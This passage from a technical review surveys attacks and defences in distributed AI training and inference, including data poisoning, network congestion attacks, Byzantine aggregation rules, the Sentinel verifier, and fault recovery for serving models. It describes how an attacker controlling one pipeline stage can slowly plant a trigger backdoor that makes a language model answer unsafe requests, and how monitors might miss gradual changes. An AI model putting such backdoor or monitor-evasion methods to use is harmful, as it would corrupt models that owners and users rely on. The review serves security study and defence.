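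Jamming had mixed effects when the attacker had also corrupted some vehicles' training data. With half the labels reversed on 47 vehicles, average accuracy was 0.731, and it fell to 0.600 when the attacker also jammed 25 others, the best performers. The network had probably lost many of the good models that would have diluted the bad ones. But with every label reversed on 70 vehicles, jamming 47 raised accuracy slightly, from 0.531 to 0.562. Demir and colleagues explain that jamming can cut off vehicles with misleading models and so stop the errors from spreading.

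*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same team, does not study jamming, but it gives another reason to protect the links, because sharing models over them made a backdoor attack harder. In this attack, the attacker alters some training data so that the model later accepts malicious messages that carry a hidden trigger. When a vehicle learned alone, altering less than 10% of its data was enough to get about 90% of these messages accepted. When vehicles shared their models, the attacker had to alter data on 70 of them to get the same result, and altering data on ten got barely more than 20% of the messages accepted.

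Jamming might remove this protection, because an isolated vehicle would have to learn alone again. The researchers didn't test the two attacks together. Their defence against reversed labels sorts each vehicle's training examples into two clusters and flags any example labelled harmless that lies closer to the malicious cluster. It can remove or relabel bad data, but it can't replace models that jamming stops from reaching a vehicle.

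### Hostile tenants on a shared GPU network

Radio jamming doesn't affect the cables in a data centre, but customers of a cloud provider may share them. *LoRDMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed study, showed how one customer could slow down others with short bursts of traffic. The attack works on networks that use RoCE, the protocol that OpenAI compared with its own Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC).

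These networks have two safeguards against overload. A switch whose queue is nearly full signals the devices feeding it to pause, so that it doesn't have to drop packets. Switches with long queues also mark the packets passing through them, and the receivers of marked packets signal the senders to slow down. The senders cut their speed sharply and then raise it gradually.

The attack exploits the way the safeguards interact. A burst from several machines fills one queue, and the pauses spread back to earlier switches, where more queues build up. Those switches mark the packets waiting there, even those going somewhere else. Senders that had no part in the burst then slow down, and they take much longer to recover than the burst lasted. This can happen even to a transfer that shares no links with the attacker's traffic.

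Short attacks are unusually effective here because the network recovers slowly, which prolongs the harm. In the synchronous 5G test, the harm ended when the jammer stopped. In simulations, an attacker controlling about 2% of the machines slowed nearly every transfer, by an average of 8% to 53% depending on the workload and the other traffic.

Wang and colleagues also ran the attack on a real cloud cluster. Performance on Nvidia's standard tests of all-reduce and similar operations fell by 18% to 56%. The tests measure only communication, so a whole training job would lose less. If the percentages mean lost bandwidth, and communication normally takes 30% of each training step, the steps would become about 7% to 38% longer. The slowdown would be smaller if the job computed and communicated at the same time.

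Limiting each tenant's average traffic is a poor defence, because a machine that fills a 100-gigabit link for one millisecond in every 100 uses only 1% of the link on average. The provider would have to limit bursts as well, but training jobs also send gradients in bursts, so a strict limit would slow down honest customers.

Oracle describes in a company blog post how it partitions the network between its GPU machines to separate its customers, and adds checks to make it harder for one machine to pose as another. Partitioning controls which machines may exchange messages, but it doesn't by itself give each customer separate cables and queues, which would keep one customer's congestion from reaching another. Switches can keep some traffic in separate queues, but the standard pause mechanism distinguishes only eight classes, far too few for every customer of a large cloud to have one. Giving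 each customer separate switches would solve the problem but cost much more.

Other researchers had already proposed changing how the two safeguards interact. In 2024 Wang and colleagues considered these changes hard to deploy because commercial switches and network cards didn't support them.

The evidence for rerouting is better. R2CC moved traffic away from failed network cards with little slowdown, and MRC kept an overloaded receiver from slowing an unrelated transfer to the same rack. Neither test included an attacker who timed bursts to do damage.

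### Congestion inside a shared machine

Tenants may share a machine as well as the network outside it. In *Congesting Distributed AI Within the Host Network*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Eriksson Kling and Gunnarsson (2026) tested what a user with no special privileges could do to an AI workload on the same machine.

The experiments used two clusters. Each machine had two processors, each with its own memory and GPUs, joined by a fast connection. One attack kept the main memory busy, and the other flooded the connection between the processors. The programs under attack ran the attention calculation, which is central to the transformer, the design behind most language models. One version kept its data in main memory and the other on the GPUs. The table shows the largest loss of speed in each case, averaged over 12 runs, with the attacker using up to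 16 of the machine's 64 processor cores.

| Where the victim kept its data | What the attacker congested | Loss on the older cluster | Loss on the newer cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | Main memory | 58% | 37% |
| Main memory | Connection between processors | 40% | 19% |
| GPU memory | Main memory | None | None |
| GPU memory | Connection between processors | 33% | 7% |

Keeping data on the GPUs completely protected the victim from the attack on main memory. On the older cluster, requests to that memory waited in the queue 7.6 times as long as usual, but the victim hardly used it. The GPUs still had to exchange results, and some of those exchanges crossed between the processors, so the other attack slowed them down. Four attacking cores were enough to cause the full 33% loss.

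The newer cluster has almost twice the bandwidth between processors, faster memory and eight GPUs per machine instead of four. All three differences probably helped, but the experiment couldn't separate their effects.

Eriksson Kling and Gunnarsson also attacked a graph neural network, which learns from connected data such as molecules or social networks. The model kept its data in main memory and fetched small pieces as needed. A constant attack on memory made training take 3.3 times as long on the older cluster's GPU and about 1.35 times as long on the newer one. An attack that used only four cores and paused for five seconds between bursts lengthened training by at most 38%. Four other attacks failed, including attempts to congest the paths GPUs use to reach each other.

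The researchers ran the attacker and the victim inside a single job, with the machine to itself, so that both programs would start at the same moment. This bypassed any limits that the cluster would place on separate jobs, so the results show what the hardware allows. A real attacker, running a separate job, might achieve less. The attacker's job would also have to be assigned to the victim's machine, which can't happen if the provider rents out only whole machines.

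Renting out whole machines is the most reliable form of isolation here, though it wastes capacity when a customer needs only one GPU. A provider that shares machines between customers could limit how much memory traffic each one generates, but Eriksson Kling and Gunnarsson note that the hardware often cannot guarantee each user a share. They tested neither defence, but their comparison supports two precautions customers can take themselves: keeping data in GPU memory and, where possible, choosing GPUs attached to the same processor.

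### How much is still unexplored

The thesis supervisor, Muoi Tran, is also the contact for Chalmers' *Bifröst* (2026), a research project on secure networks for AI training. According to the project description, network threats to distributed training are "largely unexplored". That is too strong for radio links, since Demir and colleagues cite studies of jamming federated learning from 2022 and 2023. It is also no longer quite true of shared GPU networks, where the burst attack predates the project by two years.

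Research on hostile participants seems much more developed. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) reviews 217 papers. The security threats listed in its abstract are Byzantine attacks, poisoning, and Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many participants. All three depend on what participants send.

The description still seems fair for wired clusters in other respects. The burst attack experiments and the thesis measured slowdowns in benchmarks and small workloads, so they provide little evidence about a training run on thousands of GPUs. Chalmers plans to measure the resources an attack requires and whether attacks make the finished model less accurate, and to design defences that combine changes to the network with changes to the training software. One PhD project covers the networks inside machines and data centres, and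 another covers the links between data centres, as well as volunteer networks that train over the internet.

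## Experiments with nodes that send false values

A malicious node inside a training run can do more harm than a jammer, because the other nodes will use whatever numbers it sends. The defence depends on how engineers have divided the work. Under data parallelism, many nodes send updates to the same weights, so a program can compare the updates and discard the outliers. In a pipeline, each stage uses another stage's output, and there may be nothing to compare it with.

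### Why averaging fails

Suppose five nodes each propose a change to the same weight. Four honest nodes send 1 and a malicious node sends −96. The average is (4 − 96)/5 = −18.4, so the weight moves far in the wrong direction. The median, the middle value when all five are in order, is still 1.

An attacker who can predict the honest updates can set the average to anything. For example, an average of −18.4 over five nodes requires a total of −92. The honest nodes contribute 4, so the attacker has to send −96. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that this works against any fixed weighted average to which every node contributes. Adding honest nodes doesn't help, since the attacker can send a more extreme value.

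### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

A server can take the median of each weight separately. If fewer than half of the nodes are malicious, each median stays within the range of the honest values. The trimmed mean drops the *b* highest and *b* lowest values and averages the rest. It gives the same guarantee if at most *b* nodes are malicious. A smaller *b* keeps more of the honest values but tolerates fewer attackers.

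Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates instead of one weight at a time. If up to *f* of the *n* nodes may be malicious, it works as follows:

1. Measure the distance from each update to every other update.
2. Give each update a score by adding up the squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours.
3. Use the update with the lowest score and ignore the rest.

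With five nodes and one attacker, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours, then picks an update with the lowest score. The honest nodes all send 1, so each of their updates has a score of 0. The attacker sends −96, which has a score of 2 × 97² = 18,818, so Krum picks a 1.

Krum ignores distant updates because attackers can cooperate. Suppose five of seven nodes send 1, and two attackers send −96 and −15.2. The average of all seven values is about −15.2, and the average of a set of numbers always has the smallest total squared distance to them. A rule that picked the update with the smallest total squared distance to the others would therefore pick −15.2, but Krum picks 1.

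| Rule | Most malicious nodes it tolerates out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Average | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 20 from each end | 20 |
| Krum, original version | 48 |
| Median | 49 |

Multi-Krum, a popular variant, averages several of the updates with the lowest scores. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) presents a version that also tolerates 49 dishonest nodes out of 100. No rule can tolerate 50, because if half of the nodes send 1 and the other half send −1, the values can't be used to tell which half is honest.

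### How much error gets through

Tolerating an attacker only means that the error has a limit, and the limit can be high. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, express it as:

*squared error* ≤ *κ* × *spread*

The error is the distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest updates. The spread is the average squared distance of the honest updates from that average. The number *κ* depends on the rule but is always at least *f*/(*n* − 2*f*). With 100 nodes, this minimum is 0.33 for 20 attackers, 2 for 40 and 24.5 for 49. A rule that can in theory tolerate 49 attackers may therefore give very poor results with far fewer.

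Bareilles and colleagues bound *κ* between 1.6 and 7.8 for Krum and between 1.3 and 4.4 for Multi-Krum when 20 of 100 nodes are attackers. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) had earlier given an upper limit of 8 for Krum. If *κ* is 4.4, the error could be about twice the typical distance between an honest update and the honest average.

Attackers can exploit the spread among honest values. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which three honest nodes send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, an honest value that moves the weight in the wrong direction. The paper also proves that Krum can fail in a similar way when almost half of the nodes are malicious and the attackers know every honest update.

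Honest updates differ partly because each node sees only a small sample of text at each step. Larger samples reduce this noise, but the original proof for Krum holds only when the noise is very low. With 20 attackers out of 100, the true gradient must be about 36 times as large as the typical error in one node's estimate. If the two were equal, each node would need a sample about 1,300 times as large to meet this condition. The condition is sufficient but not shown to be necessary, so Krum may work with much more noise, but without the proof's guarantee.

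Larger samples don't help when the nodes hold different kinds of data. Blanchard and colleagues assume that all honest nodes draw from the same source, which is reasonable for shuffled text in a data centre but not for hospitals with different patients. If one honest node holds nearly all the text in a certain language, its updates will be outliers under any of these rules. The filter may discard them at every step, which does the same harm as jamming that node.

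These rules also need a trustworthy machine to apply them. Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable central server. A ring all-reduce can't take a median, because it adds updates together as they travel and no node receives all the separate values. Each node could instead collect one piece of every update, take the median of that piece and send out the result, but a malicious node could then falsify the result for its piece.

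### An attack that passes the filters

Many published attacks on these filters assume that the attackers share information and coordinate their updates, which is hard to do on thousands of phones. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) tested an attack on federated learning in which the attackers don't coordinate. Each malicious client has only its own data and training program and the shared models the server has sent it, and has no information about which filter the server uses.

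The client computes an honest update and then shifts it in a harmful direction. It uses the amount the shared model changed between earlier rounds to estimate how large a shift the server will accept. The false update therefore stays roughly within the normal range of variation, so a filter that looks for outliers is likely to miss it.

The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. The test had 50 clients, 20% of them malicious. FLTrust is a defence in which the server uses a small trusted dataset of its own to compute a reference update.

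| Rule | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under XFED |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 86.5% | 10.0% |
| Median | 82.4% | 56.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4% | 29.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 81.6% | 59.6% |
| FLTrust | 80.2% | 71.4% |

Under attack, the model trained with plain averaging did no better than guessing. The filters helped, but when every client was honest, they were 4 to 6 points less accurate than averaging. On MNIST, an easier dataset of handwritten digits, the median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum lost 12 to 15 points of accuracy under attack.

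The clients in both tests had similar data, so differences in data don't explain these failures. When Mouri and colleagues made clients' data less alike in another test, the attack lowered accuracy by fewer points, because the model was already less accurate without the attack.

Mouri and colleagues claim that XFED does more damage than earlier attacks in almost all cases. But on CIFAR-10, two earlier attacks did more damage against the median, lowering accuracy by 35 and 38 points versus XFED's 26. One of them required knowledge of the filter and the other used fake clients, so XFED's main advantage is that it requires less.

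The attack still requires many clients. In a network of a million phones, 20% is 200,000 phones. Mouri and colleagues suggest that malware could infect that many without further coordination, but they have not shown this in practice. All their models were small classifiers, so it is unclear how much an attack like this would harm a large language model.

They recommend FLTrust where the server can collect a little trusted data. Collecting it partly defeats the purpose of federated learning, in which the server isn't supposed to hold any data. The trusted data must also be representative. On a dataset of customer purchases, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when the server's data was heavily biased towards some categories.

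### Why the filters don't work in a pipeline

In the twelve-node grid, B1, B3 and B4 have the same weights as B2 but process different text, so their outputs can't replace B2's. A median of all four outputs wouldn't correspond to any text.

Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position*, a paper on the robustness of decentralised pipelines, that many owners can afford only one pipeline. These owners have no other copy of stage B. The number of checks is also a problem. In federated learning, a server can filter each client's update once per round, but in a pipeline every crossing between stages needs a check in both directions.

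Errors also spread. False activations from B2 affect all of row 2, while false gradients harm only the stages before B2. Activations are therefore usually the better target for an attacker, but most research on hostile participants developed around federated learning and does not consider them.

Lu and colleagues tested both kinds of attack while fine-tuning language models on six machines, one of which was malicious. The malicious machine either reversed the sign of its activations or replaced its gradients with random noise. At an attack rate of 0.7, either attack made a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights useless, raising its perplexity from 53 to 3,226 when the attacker changed the activations and to 2,065 when it changed the gradients.

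Attacks at a rate of 0.3 had mixed results, and some attacked models were better than the clean ones. Lu and colleagues think that the clean models had trained for too long on too little data. This makes the clean results a poor baseline, but it can't explain an increase in perplexity to 3,226. They also write that perplexity rose more than 200-fold, although the largest increase in their main results is about 87-fold.

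The proposed defence is to do the work twice. In the grid, C2 would keep a copy of stage B's layers, run A2's output through it and compare the result with what B2 sent. C2 would get that output directly from A2, because B2 could otherwise invent an input, process it correctly and pass the check.

If the results differ, either B2 has cheated or C2 is raising a false alarm. The system can't distinguish the two cases, so it skips both stages for that step and passes the data to the stage after them. A malicious stage could exploit this by raising an alarm at every step, which would keep an honest neighbour's layers out of training.

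Lu and colleagues say that this method detects every attack, but they base this on a logical argument, not on measurements. They assume that only one stage is malicious and that the first stage, the last stage and a central server are honest. If B2 and C2 worked together, C2 would not report the mismatch. The check also requires the two results to be equal, but different GPU models can round the same calculation differently. Any real system would therefore have to allow small differences, and an attacker could send false values that stay within them.

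### Sentinel

Sentinel avoids doing the work twice. Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis, the company behind the Agora run, place trusted programs called verifiers between the stages. All activations and gradients pass through a verifier, which checks whether they look normal for that stage.

Training starts with a warm-up in which every node is honest. During this time, each verifier builds a running average of the activations:

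*new average* = 0.9 × *old average* + 0.1 × *average of the current activations*

A second running average, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, covers the gradients. These averages only show roughly what a stage's output looks like, regardless of the text, and don't replace the nodes' outputs as a median would.

After the warm-up, the verifier measures how far each node's output is from the running average. It uses four measures, including the average difference between the values and the share of values with the opposite sign. It treats a node as suspect if the node fails any one of them. In a test with mixed attacks, the four measures together did better than any single one.

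The verifier automatically adjusts its threshold based on the distances over the last 100 steps. It finds the range that contains the middle half of these distances and multiplies the width of that range by 1.5, which is the usual rule. For example, if the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2 with a median of 1.0, its width is 0.4, so the verifier flags any distance that differs from 1.0 by 0.6 or more. The verifier then changes the multiplier to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%.

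If B2 fails the check, the verifier leaves B2's output out of the running average and warns the verifiers further along the row that C2's output may be odd because of B2. During the backward pass, the nodes in row 2 receive the stored average gradient instead of the real one, which lets them continue without revealing to B2 that it was detected.

A node is banned after five violations, or immediately if it exceeds the threshold a hundredfold. One violation is removed from its record after 100 consecutive steps without another. This protects honest nodes that occasionally produce unusual values.

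### How well Sentinel works

Most of the tests used a model with 600 million weights on 128 workers, arranged in 16 stages with eight replicas of each. Two of the eight workers at a stage were malicious. When they sent zeros instead of activations, the final loss without verification was 11.76, about what random guessing would give. With Sentinel it was 3.81, practically the same as without an attack, and the verifiers banned the attackers after six or seven steps on average.

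The table shows some harder cases. Precision is the share of flagged nodes that were malicious, recall is the share of malicious nodes that the verifiers caught, and the F1 score combines the two.

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights, 128 workers, mixed attacks | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.8% |
| 0.6 billion weights, 256 workers, noise added to activations | 100% | 25.6% | 40.8% |
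| 1.2 billion weights, 64 workers, old activations sent again | 37.5% | 100% | 54.5% |
| 4 billion weights, 176 workers, mixed activation attacks | 94.9% | 68.6% | 79.6% |

Dolatabadi and colleagues claim F1 scores consistently above 90% in their introduction and above 85% in their conclusion. Many individual attacks gave scores above 90%, but the mixed attacks on the 0.6-billion-weight model gave 87% to 90%. Results for the largest model fell short of both claims, and nearly a third of its attackers went undetected.

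In the 64-worker experiment, the verifier did no better than one that flagged every worker. Three of the eight workers at each stage were malicious, so flagging every worker would also give a precision of 37.5% and a recall of 100%.

The main argument for Sentinel is that the attacks it misses do little harm. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an undetected attacker can move the result away from the best solution only by an amount proportional to the threshold. The tests mostly support this. The four-billion-weight model had a loss of 3.71 under attack, compared with 3.67 without one.

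But Sentinel detected none of the attackers who reversed the signs of some or all of their gradients. The worst of these attacks raised the loss from 3.82 to 3.99, which is about a 19% increase in perplexity. For comparison, losing 40% of all messages raised perplexity by less than 7% in the experiment by Weintraub and colleagues, though with a different model. An attack like this wouldn't ruin the model, but it would matter to an owner who had paid for months of training.

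Sentinel did better against attackers who knew how it worked. In one test, these attackers kept their own running averages and tried to drift slowly away from normal values, but the verifiers caught all of them. When attackers coordinated, detection stayed reliable until more than 60% of them attacked at the same moment. Above that level, the verifiers began to flag many honest nodes.

### The assumptions behind Sentinel

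Sentinel needs honest workers at the first and last stages, which handle the text and the loss. It also needs an honest warm-up, which took 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in these tests. Shorter warm-ups led to many more false alarms. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that the owner of a 40-stage model could run one complete pipeline alone at first, then let volunteers provide seven more. If the owner also ran the first and last stages of those seven, it would control 54 of the 320 nodes, or 17%. A volunteer network could run this way, but it would still depend heavily on the owner.

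The requirement that fewer than half of the workers at every stage are malicious is harder to meet. The researchers put two or three attackers among the eight workers at each stage, but real attackers wouldn't be spread so evenly. If a quarter of the workers at the 14 middle stages are malicious and the system assigns workers to stages at random, the chance that at least one stage has four or more attackers is about 80%.

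Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many attackers a system can have while keeping an honest majority at every stage. For 16 stages with eight workers each and a 1% risk of failure, it yields a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. With 100 workers at each stage, it allows 492 attackers out of 1,600, or 31%. Sentinel's guarantee is therefore much more useful in a very large network than in one of the size they tested.

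The last assumption is that all traffic goes through the verifiers and that the verifiers are honest. Routing traffic this way adds little overhead in SWARM, a system for training across volunteers' machines, because coordinating nodes already pass on all the data between stages. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested Sentinel in SWARM with 128 workers and 32 verifying coordinators on rented cloud machines, and training continued despite the attacks.

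This makes the verifiers an obvious target for denial of service. They must accept traffic from volunteers, and an attacker could flood them without having a node in the system. If one of 32 interchangeable verifiers fails, the other 31 can take over its work. In a fixed grid with a single verifier between two stages, losing that verifier would cut every pipeline at that point. If the attacker disabled all the verifiers, the owner would have to stop training or let unchecked data through. An attacker who also controlled a worker might flood the verifiers to get its false values through unchecked. Dolatabadi and colleagues did not test attacks on the verifiers.

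### A backdoor from one middle stage

All the attacks on pipelines described so far make the model worse in general. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) tests a less visible attack. It aims to make the model work normally until a user's request contains a secret trigger word, and then answer requests it should refuse.

In one experiment, an attacker targeted a Llama model with one billion weights during fine-tuning on financial conversations. Four nodes each held a quarter of the layers, and the attacker controlled only the second. It couldn't see the text or the model's answers. But the original model was public, so the attacker could train a private copy beforehand, changing only the layers it would later control. During the real fine-tuning, it added the resulting weight changes to its own layers a little at a time.

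With the trigger word, the finished model answered 94% of unsafe requests, compared with 20% for a model that had gone through the same fine-tuning without an attack. The loss on new financial text barely changed. The backdoor still worked in more than 60% of cases after the researchers gave the model extra safety training. When they added the whole change at once instead, the loss jumped at the start of training and the safety training later removed the backdoor.

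The experiment used one small model and one dataset, and another AI model judged which answers were unsafe. The safety training didn't include the trigger word, which the owner wouldn't know. The attacker had to know which layers it would get, although it could prepare a change for each possible stage. But the experiment shows that an attacker can change how a model behaves without having the data or most of the model.

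### Would monitoring catch the backdoor?

An owner who watched only the loss would probably have missed this attack. *Backdoor in the Middle*, a blog post about the study from Gensyn, the lead authors' employer, goes further and warns that verification based on learning "may not provide any security". The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because the researchers didn't test any defence. Sentinel monitors activations, which can change even when the loss does not.

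There are good reasons to doubt that Sentinel would catch the backdoor attack. In the backdoor experiment, each stage had only one node, so Sentinel's running average would have come entirely from the attacker's output. After ten steps, values from before those steps make up only about a third of the average. If each small change stayed below the threshold, the average would shift with the attacker's output towards the backdoor.

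More replicas would help, since most of the average would then come from honest nodes. They would also make the attack harder, because if B2 changed only its own weights, comparing them with the clean copies on B1, B3 and B4 would expose the difference. To change all four copies, B2 would have to put the backdoor into the gradients it contributes to the all-reduce, and Sentinel doesn't check those gradients.

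A median or Krum could filter the updates in the all-reduce, and Dolatabadi and colleagues ran Sentinel together with Krum. Training worked about as well as before, but the attackers in that test falsified only the traffic between stages. The test therefore showed that the two defences are compatible, but not that they stop a backdoor. XFED suggests that a patient attacker could keep each false update within the normal range.

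The proof that undetected attackers do little harm doesn't rule out backdoors either. It concerns how close training gets to a good solution on ordinary data. A model can score well on financial conversations and still have a backdoor, because ordinary data hardly ever contains the trigger. Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats that Sentinel doesn't address.

### What checking costs

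Duplicate computation has a better chance of catching the backdoor. An honest checker could keep its own copy of stage B and update that copy itself. B2's output would stop matching the checker's as soon as B2 added something to its weights, and the mismatch would last for the rest of training. If the checker copied its weights from B2, it would copy the backdoor too. None of these studies tested this method.

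Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that checking everything halves the speed of training, because half of the workers only repeat the others' work. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it, but it is hard to see how full duplication could slow training much less.

Sentinel's verifiers need no GPU. Dolatabadi and colleagues quote cloud prices of $1.21 an hour for a worker and $0.15 for a verifier, so 32 verifiers for 128 workers would add about 3% to the bill. This estimate leaves out the slower warm-up and the machines the owner has to provide.

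Repeating only a random sample of the work takes less computation than duplicating all of it. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject this approach because some attacks ruin training within a few steps. Checking 5% of steps would miss a ten-step attack about 60% of the time. But attacks that quickly ruin a model are easy to see in the loss, and the owner can go back to a checkpoint. The backdoor doesn't show in the loss, but it leaves a lasting mismatch. Over 100 steps, the same 5% sample would miss it less than 1% of the time if the mismatch was larger than normal rounding differences.

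| Check | Extra cost | Who must be honest | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating all the work, as Lu and colleagues propose | About half the speed | First and last stages, central server, and all but one stage | Neighbouring stages that cooperate |
| Repeating a random 5% | About 5% more computing | Whoever repeats the work | Short attacks |
| Sentinel | About 3% more for machines, plus the warm-up | First and last stages, verifiers, and most workers at every stage | Small or gradual changes, and false values in the all-reduce |

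## Experiments on models and agents that answer across a network

Recovering from a node failure is in one way easier after training than during it, because the model's weights no longer change and a replacement node can load them from any surviving copy. But each node also holds temporary data for the conversations in progress, which is lost when the node fails. Delays also matter more, because users notice a pause within seconds.

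### The key-value cache

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid reprocessing the whole text every time, each layer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. These make up the key-value cache. The model first fills the cache from the user's prompt. This phase is called prefill, and the model can process many tokens at once during it. The model then adds to the cache with every token it writes.

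The cache can be large. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, calculate that a model the size of GPT-3 needs 9.6 GB of cache for one text of 2,048 tokens. *GhostServe* (2026), which describes a system for saving the cache, reports more than 300 GB for long inputs. Operators can keep spare copies of the weights for months, but the cache differs for every conversation and grows with every token.

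### Petals

Petals was an early attempt to run large models as pipelines on volunteers' machines, called servers. The user's computer, called the client, picks the fastest chain of servers that together hold all the model's layers, based on the network delays it has measured and the computing speeds the servers report.

The servers hold the key-value cache for their layers, but the client keeps a copy of every input it has sent to each stage. When a server fails, recovery takes three steps:

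1. The client stops using that server and finds the fastest replacement, which may be several servers that cover the missing layers between them.
2. It sends the replacement all the inputs that the failed stage had received during the conversation.
3. The replacement runs them through its layers, which rebuilds the lost cache, and the answer continues.

The other stages keep their caches. If all the servers holding certain layers leave, some of the remaining servers switch to those layers.

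Borzunov and colleagues tested this on a model with 7.1 billion weights, split into four stages, by making transfers between stages fail at random. They compared it with restarting the answer after each failure, and with keeping no cache and reprocessing the whole text for every token. The table gives speeds in tokens per second for texts of 1,024 tokens.

| Transfers that fail | Start again | No cache | Petals |
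|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11.8 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 7.76 |
| 1 in 100 | Not finished after an hour | 0.89 | 2.17 |

Starting again after a failure works well only while failures are unlikely within a single answer. The measured speeds are consistent with five transfers per token, one into each stage and one back to the client, or 5,120 for the whole text. If one transfer in 1,000 fails, the chance of finishing without a failure is 0.999⁵¹²⁰, or about 0.6%, so most attempts end in another restart.

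In a real-world test, 14 servers in Europe and North America ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, at 0.83 tokens per second. Three powerful GPUs in one machine ran it at 2.46 tokens per second. Borzunov and colleagues also shut down random servers to check that the answers stayed correct, but they give no recovery times.

Petals was designed to handle servers that disconnect, but not servers that send false information. The client and the next stage can check that they received the same numbers, but not that the numbers are correct. A malicious server could also report a false speed to attract more users, then drop their conversations or corrupt the answers.

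### Four ways to recover from one failure

The same test allows a rough comparison of recovery methods. Suppose the server for one eight-layer stage fails after the model has processed 512 tokens. The simplest method is to start again, which takes about 33 seconds at 15.5 tokens per second. The new answer may also differ from the one the user was reading, since models usually choose tokens partly at random.

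A better option is to save the text and run it through all the stages in one pass, as in prefill. The no-cache test did this for every token, and a pass over 512 tokens took about 1.1 seconds. Petals rebuilds only the failed stage, so one pass over the stored inputs should take about a quarter as long. The fourth option is to keep a live replica of the stage's cache on another node.

| Method | Extra memory for the failed stage | Extra memory for all four stages | Delay |
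|---|---|---|---|
| Start again | None | None | 33 seconds |
| Reprocess the saved text | – | About 2 KB | 1.1 seconds |
| Replay stored inputs | 8 MB | 34 MB | 0.3 seconds in theory, about 7 in the test |
| Live replica of the cache | 134 MB | 503 MB | Almost none |

These delays leave out the time needed to notice the failure and connect a replacement that already holds the weights. The seven seconds comes from the table of speeds, where a text took about 36 seconds longer with one failure per 1,000 transfers than with none. At that rate a text would have had about five failures, so each added about seven seconds. Borzunov and colleagues describe their implementation as less mature than the standard one, which may explain why replay took so much longer than it should have.

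The replica needs 16 times as much memory as the stored inputs, because each of the eight layers stores both a key and a value as large as the input. One short conversation fits in memory at that size, but thousands of long ones may not. Reprocessing the text needs hardly any memory, but it takes longer as the text grows and uses computing power that other users are waiting for.

### Mixture-of-experts models

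In a mixture-of-experts model, the loss of one GPU can stop the service for everyone, because any token may need the experts on that GPU. The usual software also can't change its list of GPUs after it starts, so operators have to restart the whole system after a failure.

Three teams have built systems that avoid this restart, described in *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (Zhang, Tam and colleagues, 2026). Each team caused a single failure and compared the pause with the pause from a full restart.

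| Study | Model | Hardware | Full restart | New system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | 48 GPUs | 348 seconds | 11 seconds, then 8 more when the GPU rejoined |
| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | 80 Huawei chips | 83 seconds | 10 seconds, or about 53 if a chip had to load experts from disk |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mixtral 8×7B | 16 GPUs | 64 seconds | 0.3 to 0.4 seconds |

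The restart times are not directly comparable. For example, Li and colleagues left out part of the startup process and used a saved version of the compiled model. Compiling it from scratch would have added almost 13 minutes.

In the system that Sun and colleagues built, a GPU that receives no signal from another GPU for one second marks that GPU as inactive and continues without it. The software then relocates the lost experts, copying them from other GPUs if it can and otherwise from backups in the machines' ordinary memory, which take up about 670 GB in total. Throughput returned to 95% of normal within 52 seconds. With 16 GPUs lost at once, each pause lasted no more than 21 seconds. In normal operation, throughput stayed within 4.4% of a standard system's.

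However, the answers in progress fail, and users have to send their requests again. An attacker could also exploit the second pause by crashing the same GPU each time the service recovered, which would stop all answers for about 19 seconds in every 52. The operator could avoid this by leaving that GPU out. An attacker could also get a healthy GPU removed by delaying its messages beyond the one-second limit.

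Li and colleagues recover conversations with little overhead by reprocessing the text. The prompt and the partial answer are still in ordinary memory, so another chip can treat them as one long prompt and continue. Zhang and colleagues instead copy the cache to a separate machine after every token, during gaps in the network traffic. Copying barely slowed the system, which produced 1,147 tokens per second with it and 1,148 without. Pausing to save the cache every eight tokens cut throughput by more than half. After a failure, fetching the saved cache was about ten times faster than reprocessing the text.

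Experts are easier to replace because they don't store the conversation. Tarragon, the system in this study, keeps inactive copies of experts on other GPUs, and when an expert fails, it sends the same input to a copy.

Zhang and colleagues probably overstate their advantage over a restart. They estimate the pause after a restart as:

*pause* = *T* + *L* × *p* + [(*i* − 1) × *L* + *ℓ*] × *d*

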